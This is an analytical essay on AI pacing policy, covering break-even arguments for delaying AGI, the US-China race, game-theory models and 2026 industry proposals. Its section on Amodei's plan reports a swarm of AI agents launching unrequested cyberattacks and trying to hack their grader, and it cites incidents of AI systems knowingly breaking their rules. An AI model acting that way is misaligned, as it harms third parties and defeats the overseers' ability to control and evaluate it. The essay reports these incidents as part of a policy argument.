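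Bostrom also suggests reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) quickly and then slowing down before its full release. AGI means AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of mental work. He expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers could then test the actual system instead of guessing about it. In his scenarios, research removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months after AGI arrives and 25 percent for the following year, then slows down. If AGI is five years away and the risk today is 20 percent, the best pause lasts four to nine months and falls between AGI's arrival and its full release.

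This supports accelerationists on research and their opponents on deployment. It depends on Bostrom's guess about when safety research works best. If researchers can learn nearly as much from today's models, there is less reason to hurry toward AGI. The plan also works only if someone stops at the right moment. A leading developer could use up its lead on safety work, but Bostrom thinks that any lead is now just a few months.

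Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as accelerationism and calls that position abhorrent. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. That is a strong objection to basing policy on the waiting times. Bostrom doesn't claim that this view of ethics is correct, and he told another critic in the same discussion that it may be one component of a better view. The waiting times are still useful as an estimate of people's self-interest. Other things equal, people who are old, sick or poor should want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Jones likewise finds that poorer people should be more willing to gamble, because extra consumption is worth more to them.

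### Counting future generations

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) gives the classic argument for putting safety ahead of speed. He argues that advanced technology could support a vast number of happy lives across the reachable universe, and that every year of delay wastes some of that potential. But extinction would waste all of it, so he concludes that people who want to maximize total well-being should prioritize making sure humanity reaches that future over reaching it sooner.

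If civilization could last a billion years, a year's delay loses about a billionth of its future, so the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than one in a billion. Even counting only ten future people for every person now alive lowers the break-even threshold from 0.4 percentage points to about 0.03.

Delay also puts future generations at risk, because something else could wipe out humanity in the meantime. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger of launching AI against these other risks. Suppose war and pandemics carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, and safe AI would remove it. To be worthwhile, a year's delay must then cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points, which is a million times the threshold of one in a billion.

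Binder was surprised by how easily taking a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole. People who care about the far future therefore have reason to accept a delay, but not an endless one.

When Jones puts more weight on the future and assumes that AI brings infinite consumption and doubles life expectancy, the acceptable risk rises to about 91 percent, because all future generations would live longer too. But this result is no argument against a delay, because they would also live longer if AI arrived ten years late.

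Matthew Barnett gives the fullest accelerationist answer in a forum post dated January 26, 2026, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. He argues that people can predict only the near-term effects of what they do. He says experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do in thirty years, so nobody should impose huge sacrifices on living people for the sake of benefits over a billion years. He adds that an AI that killed everyone, unlike an asteroid, would probably survive and build a civilization of its own, so the universe would not be empty. In his view, the loss to count is the 8 billion people alive today.

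The comparison with housing is weaker than it looks, because extinction is permanent, while the effects of a housing policy become hard to trace as later events swamp them. Barnett's point about replacement is more serious, though it depends on an AI civilization being about as valuable as a human one. David Denkenberger replied in the comments that the two are very unlikely to have exactly the same value, and that even a small difference would be enormous on a cosmic scale. Barnett answered that humans will probably lose control eventually, so preventing a takeover now only delays this. Denkenberger responded that the stakes stay astronomical unless eventual loss of control is practically certain. Another commenter, Charlie Guthmann, complained that Barnett treats the harms of AI as unknowable and the benefits as guaranteed.

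Barnett accepts the break-even rule for people now alive. He would clearly accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, and he would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one. The rule gives the same answers, since a one-year delay must cut the risk by about 0.4 points to break even and a ten-year delay by about 4. (He says nearly a billion people would die for lack of AI in the ten years. At today's death rate, the figure would be about 600 million, even if AI could prevent every death.) He opposes delay because he thinks extinction is very unlikely and waiting would hardly change the odds.

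### Whether a delay lowers the risk at all

Barnett argues that technologies become safer through use. Engineers improved planes, cars, elevators and anesthesia by watching what went wrong and fixing it in the next version, and he thinks halting AI development would mostly interrupt the same process.

That works for failures that people survive. Investigators can study the wreck after a plane crash, but nobody could study a disaster that killed everyone. The argument also gives little support to going faster. The commenter titotal pointed out that society finds it harder to adapt when a technology changes very quickly. Under pacing, people would keep using existing models and have longer to find their faults before the next ones arrived.

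A badly designed slowdown could raise the risk. Bostrom lists many ways this could happen. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause. AI would then leap ahead when the pause ended, and society would have had no practice with the intermediate models. Work might move to less careful developers, or to military programs if the rules exempt them. Companies might spend their time on paperwork that doesn't improve safety. How likely these problems are depends on the measure. For example, a ban on large training runs alone would let unused computing power pile up, while a limit on chip production would not. On the other hand, developers racing one another may skimp on safety, and if they do, slowing the race would remove some risk.

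Nobody has measured how much risk a year of safety research removes, and Bostrom's rates are assumptions. Whether a delay is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how dangerous a person thinks AI is. If the risk of extinction is 10 percent, a year of research has to remove only a twenty-fifth of it to reach the threshold of 0.4 percentage points. If the risk is 0.5 percent, the research has to remove four-fifths of it, which is hard to believe. Someone who shares Barnett's low estimate can reasonably reject a delay for the sake of people now alive, but someone who puts the risk at 10 percent would need to be very pessimistic about safety research to agree with him.

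### Whether haste could bring a longer stop

Accelerationists might also have a selfish reason for caution. Petillo (2025) argues in *PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides* that an AI disaster could turn the public against the technology for decades. The post compares AI to nuclear power, which is statistically safer than fossil fuels but stagnated after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. On this argument, anyone who wants the most AI in the long run should accept sensible safety measures now. This could persuade even a believer in e/acc, who gives human welfare no special weight.

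Petillo wrote the post as an April Fools' joke. In a serious follow-up, *Explaining the Joke*, he conceded that its arguments had some truth, but wrote that the public's response to a disaster would depend on the ideas and policies people had prepared beforehand. A long stop after a disaster is therefore possible but far from certain. The original post also gives no evidence that accidents, rather than, say, construction costs, held nuclear power back.

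Even if the comparison is right, it supports precautions that cause little delay much better than long pauses. Suppose a disaster would stop AI development for 20 years. A one-year slowdown saves time only if it makes such a disaster more than 5 percentage points less likely, which is a large reduction. A safety rule that delays AI by two weeks needs to make it only about 0.2 percentage points less likely.

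A brief moratorium could also become a permanent ban, Bostrom warns, especially if it grew out of a broad political movement against AI. A public backlash might not stop the most dangerous work either. One reader of Petillo's post noted that the famous nuclear accidents all happened in civilian programs, and that the arms race is a separate matter. A backlash against AI could likewise shut down commercial products while military projects continued.

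## What the United States and China are said to be racing for

The break-even rule assumes that humanity makes a single decision, but the United States and China decide separately. Accelerationists think this defeats the case for delay, because if only the United States slows down, Americans give up the benefits while the danger from Chinese development remains.

The argument has three premises: China would not slow down if the United States did, the United States would then lose its lead, and a Chinese lead would have grave consequences. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a short version from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a moratorium on superintelligence by one country alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

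The argument fails if any of its premises is false. Someone can dread a Chinese lead and still want to slow down, as Amodei does. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that he thinks companies in democracies can slow down by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, but no more. The first two premises concern China's behavior and the size of that lead. The third depends on what the race is for, and people mean quite different things by winning it.

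### Three meanings of winning

In the most dramatic account, the two countries are racing for a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's 2014 term for a technological lead big enough to let its owner dominate the world. People who expect such a lead usually expect AI to start improving itself. They argue that once AI does most AI research, each generation can build a better one sooner, and a lead of a few months might grow until nobody can catch up. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind".

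Winning can also mean adopting AI most widely, in factories, offices and armies. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that whichever country integrates new technology into warfare fastest wins. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes China's main AI plan as a program to spread AI through industry.

Other people want their country to supply the technology that everyone else builds on. Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, models and software.

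A country could win the race in one sense and lose it in another. Bauschard imagines an American model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while Chinese AI runs in more factories, cars and hospitals. The different goals also support opposite policies, since someone who wants a decisive advantage has reason to keep chips from China, while someone who wants to supply the world has reason to sell them there.

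### Electricity, cars and nuclear weapons

In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander argues that electricity made Thomas Edison rich but gave America no lasting power over other countries, and every developed country has it today. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich from cars, but Toyota later became just as important. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or doesn't. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, because a country two years behind has slightly worse AI rather than none.

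If winning means adoption, the comparison with electricity and cars mostly counts against the third premise. A country that adopts AI slowly will be poorer than it could have been, but its rival's success won't be the cause. Alexander does understate the military side. In the Second World War, American car makers switched to building tanks and bombers, which mattered a great deal because America had so many factories, regardless of who had invented the car. Bauschard makes a similar point about AI-driven drones, which need minerals, factories and trained engineers as well as a good model. Countries take decades to build that capacity, so slowing frontier research for a few months would barely affect it.

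Supplying the technology brings profits and some leverage, since a supplier can threaten to cut customers off. Car exporters have little of this leverage because buyers can usually go to another manufacturer, but makers of advanced chips have more. Being first doesn't guarantee leverage. Alexander gives the example of computers, which British and American researchers pioneered, though the center of chip manufacturing is now Taiwan. Leverage over AI models may also be weak. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, finds that open models keep closing the gap with the frontier within months, which gives smaller states another source. A Chinese lead in supply would be a commercial loss and a nuisance to American diplomacy, but calling it "grave" seems too strong.

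That leaves the decisive advantage, for which nuclear weapons are the right comparison. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, yet it didn't dominate the world, and the Soviet Union still built a bomb. In a forum post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz adds that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and failed to impose its will on either. China is a much harder target because it has nuclear weapons of its own. To get around them, an AI-equipped rival would have to find and destroy submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defense that stops every missile. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report that the political scientist James Fearon argues countermeasures could defeat such plans even if a superintelligence made them. They think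 it is very hard to predict whether countermeasures would work.

Alexander makes an exception to his comparison for AI that can rapidly improve itself, since a country six months behind might find overnight that its rival had fusion power and starships. But he thinks a developer would have no chance to correct an AI that changed so fast, so winning that race would probably be fatal too. He complains that people inconsistently treat AI as an ordinary technology when asked about safety and as deciding the fate of the world when asked about China.

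This is a fair complaint about some accelerationists, but it leaves out a large middle ground. Rendall and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could soon produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, a one-year lead would be worth ten years of ordinary progress. That probably wouldn't neutralize either country's nuclear arsenal, but it could decide a conventional war over Taiwan. Alexander concedes that AI might tip the balance of a badly timed war. The third premise is therefore plausible in a moderate form, in which a Chinese lead of a year or more during very fast progress would be a serious military problem, though not obviously a permanent one.

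Bauschard accuses Amodei of the same inconsistency that bothers Alexander: Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, then assumes that Chinese AI will obey the Chinese state. This is a little unfair, because Amodei thinks a Chinese lead is bad in either case. In the passage Bauschard quotes, he says that Chinese projects will run risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if they avoid those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily. His claim that American companies are careful is weaker. Rendall and colleagues cite incidents from the summer of 2026, one involving OpenAI's agents, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them.

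### How bad a controlled Chinese victory would be

Alexander thinks that if China won decisively and kept control of its AI, this would matter much less than people expect. He argues that Xi Jinping put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, which would be impossible against a ruler with such advanced technology. He also thinks there would be so much wealth that any leader who wasn't a sadist could let people live as they liked.

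That is very optimistic, since rulers persecute people out of ideology and revenge as well as fear. The researcher Katja Grace suggests more modestly in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) that people anywhere, with so much intelligence to help them, would probably have a similar chance of creating a good future. Her friends objected that a foolish government might permanently lock in its values before thinking them through, and Grace conceded that the question was complicated. Their worry also applies to an American government, though most Americans would reasonably prefer to run that risk with their own. But whether they should accept a higher chance of extinction to avoid a Chinese victory depends on how much worse extinction would be.

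Belief in a decisive advantage also creates a danger of war. If American officials think the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world, Chinese officials can think so too, which would give them a strong reason to stop the United States before it finished. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions that motivate the race also make it so dangerous. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research, but they think the chance would rise sharply if one side could see that the other's AI was improving itself very fast. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a milder spiral that has already begun, in which American technology controls lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, potentially around Taiwan.

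### A game with two countries

Accelerationists often describe the race as a trap that neither country can leave even if both would like to. A simple game shows when this is true. Each country either slows down or races. If both slow down, each gets 3 points. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2.

Racing is then always the better choice. A country that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival slows down, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival also races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down.

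Now suppose that any race, by one country or both, has a probability p of causing a catastrophe worth 0 to both. Every payoff that involves racing is then multiplied by 1 − p. Racing alone is worth 4 × (1 − p), which is less than 3 once p exceeds 25 percent. Above that level, a country does best to slow down if its rival slows down. If its rival races, it still does best to race, because dropping out wouldn't protect it from the catastrophe, and 2 × (1 − p) is more than 1 × (1 − p) for any p below 100 percent.

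| What one country gets | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slows down, no risk of catastrophe | 3 | 1 |
| Races, no risk of catastrophe | 4 | 2 |
| Slows down, 40% risk | 3 | 0.6 |
| Races, 40% risk | 2.4 | 1.2 |

With a 40 percent risk, the game has two stable outcomes, one where both countries slow down and one where both race. In either case, neither country wants to switch alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they don't trust the others to stay.

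Trust therefore matters more in this game than in a prisoner's dilemma. A country should slow down if the chance that its rival will do the same is at least (1 − p)/3p, where p is the risk of catastrophe. That threshold is 78 percent when the risk is 30 percent, 50 percent when it is 40 percent, and 33 percent when it is 50 percent. So a way to check what the other side is doing could be very useful, even if it sometimes missed a violation.

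The 25 percent threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. A catastrophe is only one point worse than losing the race, which is hard to believe if the catastrophe is human extinction. If the payoff for a catastrophe is −16 instead of 0, the threshold falls to 5 percent.

The game also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If it does, slowing down can be right even when the rival races. Suppose a catastrophe has a payoff of −16 and one racing country creates a 10 percent risk. The other country should stay out if joining would push the risk above 15 percent. But if the two governments disagree about the danger, one government's caution may achieve little. A country that believes the risk is low will race, and its more worried rival may then have to race as well.

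### What the published models add

Grace's 2022 essay contains an early version of this game. She set the chance of doom at 50 percent and found that each player should copy the other. She also built a more detailed model, in which a player divides its effort between speed and safety, and its safety research partly helps its rival. Even if the AI had a 7 percent chance of causing doom and the opponent put everything into speed, the player's best strategy was to put everything into safety, because making the likely winner safer was worth more than a chance of winning. Grace says the models are probably not very good, but they show that "they will race anyway" doesn't settle what to do.

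The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams each choose how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest score, its skill minus its precautions, builds the first AI, and the chance of disaster depends on how many precautions it skipped. The model includes a number for enmity, which is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

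If two bitter enemies know nothing about either side's skill, and skipping all precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in skill, each team takes half the possible precautions and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams, the risk is 80 percent. If the two enemies become half as hostile, they take every precaution and the risk disappears. The third premise of the race argument is a claim about this level of hostility. The worse each side thinks the other's victory would be, the more risk it will take to prevent it, so exaggerating the danger of a Chinese lead makes a disaster more likely.

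*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), uses a model closer to the two-country game above. In it, someone always builds AGI, and a country that accelerates alone is more likely to be first. Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 4, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 75 percent. Accelerating then gains the country a quarter of the difference between first and second, or 1.5. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the expected harm from the added danger is below 1.5, and mutual restraint is stable if it is higher. If being second is worth 8, as it might be if AI resembles electricity, the threshold falls to 0.5.

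The August 2026 forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* concludes that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose. Unlike the RAND model, its model assumes that nobody wins if both sides hold back, which fits a full pause. The RAND model fits pacing better, because one side still finishes first. The post was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, an opponent of the AI safety movement, who argued that building AGI and using it are the same act. A country that stopped would have nothing to retaliate with, so Ash thought restraint could work only if the chance of doom was well above 50 percent. In the post's model, that figure is right only if doom is about as bad as victory is good. If doom is nine times as bad, 10 percent is enough.

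Ash still has a point about secret projects. How bad it is to lose may not change whether a joint pause can hold, but it does change how much trust each side needs to start one. In the game above, with a 40 percent risk, a country needs 50 percent confidence in its rival. If losing the race were as bad as the catastrophe, it would need 67 percent. If losing were somewhat less bad, with a payoff of 1.5 instead of 1, it would need 33 percent. A country that could survive losing would therefore have less to fear from slowing down, which gives some support to *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). It recommends that the United States invest in resilience and in countering AI-enabled attacks, whoever is ahead.

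Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much more pessimistic. In his model, the race has already begun and the winner takes everything, as in the right-hand column of the table. The catastrophe threatens both players whatever each of them does, so it doesn't affect their decision, and they race however terrible it is. He thinks that making developers liable for harm, or making the winner share the prize, could change their minds. His result is a serious warning if AI gives a decisive advantage. But it assumes that the loser gets almost nothing and that the rival is certain to press on, so it has little bearing on a race for adoption or exports.

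In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that develop AI and can keep adjusting their speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of that research. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium they find. At moderate levels, both racing and pacing are possible, and at high levels only pacing is. The leader can lower the danger by pausing, even if its rival keeps going. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

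They also find that restraint is harder when firms can hide what they have built, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that more information made things worse. In Armstrong's model, full information raises the risk for two enemy teams from 50 to 67 percent, because a team that sees a close rival cuts back on safety. But those teams choose only once. When players can watch and respond, as governments can, openness lets each side notice cheating before falling far behind.

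Roussel and colleagues compare countries of unequal strength and assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In their analysis, countries of nearly equal strength are the most tempted to race. When one country is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the weaker one gambles on catching up. They argue that a moratorium could serve both countries' interests if their leaders thought a catastrophe would be bad enough, though they concede that the room for one currently looks limited.

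These models show that the race argument depends on how likely losing control is and how much winning is worth, though none of them measures either in the real world. Someone who thinks the chance of losing control is tiny can consistently call the race a prisoner's dilemma, but someone who puts that chance at 10 percent or more usually can't, unless they think winning is worth an enormous amount.

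### How the race idea spread in Washington

Transformer traces the American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Scale AI and Palantir, which sell AI to the military, cited the same threat to argue for a bigger Pentagon budget. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chip-making equipment.

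The idea of a decisive advantage caught on among officials after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Essays by Amodei and Aschenbrenner spread it further in 2024. That year a congressional advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI first. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission cited no evidence that China's government was pursuing AGI to gain such an advantage, as Mateusz notes.

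The Trump administration still described AI as a race. The cover of its 2025 AI Action Plan carried the words "Winning the Race", according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), and by September 2026 Trump was declaring, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But the meaning of the race had changed. Trump's adviser Sriram Krishnan called imminent AGI "a distraction", and officials talked more about exporting American technology.

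Companies also cited China in support of a wide range of things they wanted. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said a California safety bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's advice on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in support of looser copyright rules for training data. Transformer also notes that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for billions of dollars, telling intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

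Nearly everyone in this dispute has an interest, which is a reason not to dismiss the race argument as just lobbying. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which works on catastrophic risks and has also funded RAND. Two of the people behind *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Nvidia says America wins by selling its chips abroad, while Anthropic wants to restrict sales to China. Both companies could profit from the policy they recommend, so no one can tell from their interests which of them is right.

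A speaker's interest matters most when listeners can't check a claim themselves. Officials had good reason to doubt Altman's story about a secret Chinese project until someone confirmed it. But military analysts with no shares in an AI company can examine the claim that a one-year lead could decide a war over Taiwan.

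## Whether a slowdown could include China

The race argument assumes that China would keep going if the United States slowed down. Nobody has really tested this. The two governments talked about AI repeatedly in 2026, but mainly about warnings, model testing and human control of weapons. Their public statements don't commit either country to limiting how capable its AI becomes.

The main American proposals of 2026 also ask for much less than a one-sided stop.

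### Amodei's plan

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, for two reasons. First, he argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was doing more of the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

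Amodei's plan has three steps, though he doesn't insist on their order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible.

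Under this plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

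This is an informed judgment, and it doesn't have to be exactly right. By the earlier break-even rule for people now alive, even a complete two-year delay would need to cut the risk of extinction by only about 0.8 percentage points to save more lives than it lost.

His assurance about China is harder to accept. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". An agreement among American companies would keep each of them from losing ground to the others, but it wouldn't stop Chinese developers from catching up, so the United States' lead would shrink unless China slowed down too.

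*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, outlines a law with five elements. Developers would assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would slow frontier progress more generally. Amodei again rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he thinks companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

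Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism instead of arguing for it. The optimism matters a lot because building very powerful AI before China does would be no victory if nobody can yet build it safely at any realistic speed.

Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Bauschard agrees with him that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Amodei is asking China to accept a slower race and a shortage of the best chips at the same time. The two demands are compatible, since the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles in the 1970s while Western countries restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. But the chip shortage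 makes a slower race less attractive to China.

Anthropic's conduct so far should reassure people who fear it will hand the lead to China. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed training. Earlier in November, though, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) covered an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. A company can delay one step in a program that is speeding up overall. Doing so isn't much of a unilateral slowdown, though critics may call it hypocrisy.

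### OpenAI's plan

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded favorably to Amodei's first essay. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Labs would raise a limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate for the next level. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

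An agreement like this needs a way to measure models' ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity is a single number and takes little compute to calculate, so labs could agree on a minimum and lower it in stages.

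Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push labs toward reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and developers reward success. That training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan's objection is serious even among labs that trust one another, and it would matter more between rival countries, because each would suspect the other of having found a way around the limit.

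Altman and Brockman addressed their proposal to labs. It would cover China only if Chinese labs joined, either by choice or because their government made them. Otherwise it has the same weakness as Amodei's agreement among companies in democracies, which leaves China out.

### How accelerationists replied

Trump said that China would gain most from a slowdown. Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium.

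Johnson's objection applies to a moratorium, which Amodei also opposes. Trump's objection applies more to Amodei's plan, because companies in democracies might slow down before China agreed to anything. China's gain would then depend on how large the American lead was and how long the slowdown lasted.

David Sacks accepted voluntary slowdowns and preferred liability to an approval regime, but he opposed exempting labs from antitrust law. An exemption matters because competitors that agree to hold back a product can look a lot like a cartel. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Without that support, each company would have to slow down alone while its competitors passed it.

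Sacks has reason to be suspicious, since an exemption could also help the biggest labs protect themselves from newer firms. But liability is a poor substitute for coordination when the possible damage is very large. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so once the damage is enough to bankrupt it, greater damage adds little deterrence. Liability could also slow American labs while leaving many Chinese ones unaffected, so anyone who accepts it already accepts that some safety measures are worth risking some ground in the race.

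Critics of the industry attacked Amodei from the other direction. Karpf agrees that competition for market share and investors' money is dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is currently winning that competition. Karpf also doubts that AI companies should be allowed to police themselves.

The White House mostly chose to let them. On September 29 Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) describes four layers of controls and audits, and says the signatories left open turning them into law. Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar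 to his embedded evaluators.

So the administration rejects a slowdown but has endorsed outside checks, which are part of a plan for one. These checks don't slow AI development by themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

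### What China wants

Chinese leaders talk about AI safety more readily than Trump does. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, Trump dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). At a November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

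Xi's words don't prove that China would slow down. A country that is behind has good reason to urge caution on the country that is ahead, and calling for coordination commits it to nothing. But his statements do count against the idea that China would refuse even to discuss limits, and at the moment the American president is the one refusing.

China's domestic rules are better evidence than speeches of whether it would join a slowdown, but that evidence is mixed. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could sway opinion. The content must also reflect "core socialist values". The government can therefore hold back a Chinese company's product, which the American government usually doesn't do. But the measures mainly protect political control, and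 they exempt research and development that companies don't offer to the public, so a lab could train an extremely dangerous model for its own use without breaking them.

Chinese experts and officials have also written about loss of control. In 2024, a national standards committee listed it among the risks of AI in a non-binding safety framework. In March of that year, Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing and agreed that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. That is close to the speed limit on recursive self-improvement that Amodei now wants in American law. But governments would have to enforce such a limit, which is much harder than getting scientists to agree on it.

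China's industrial policy gives it some reason to accept pacing. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for spreading AI through factories, services and government. Companies could keep doing this with existing models under pacing, so China could slow frontier development somewhat and still pursue most of the plan. But DeepSeek says its goal is AGI, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive announced that his company was working toward superintelligence. If the government expected these efforts to succeed, it might be much less willing to hold them back.

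### What the two governments have agreed

On September 20, in Manhattan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the countries held what China's commerce ministry called their first AI dialogue during the same round of trade talks.

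Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another dialogue in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. Trump uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American wording doesn't mean that the talks are specifically about machines far smarter than people.

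The Associated Press, in Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), reported no major breakthroughs at the summit. It quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the new working-level contacts as an effort to make stability between the countries more durable. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to make a habit of talking before an emergency forces them to.

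A US-China warning channel for AI incidents is worth having. If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American lab and attacked Chinese banks, a quick call could stop Chinese officials from mistaking an accident for an act of war. But the channel needs someone to answer and a rule for when to call. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

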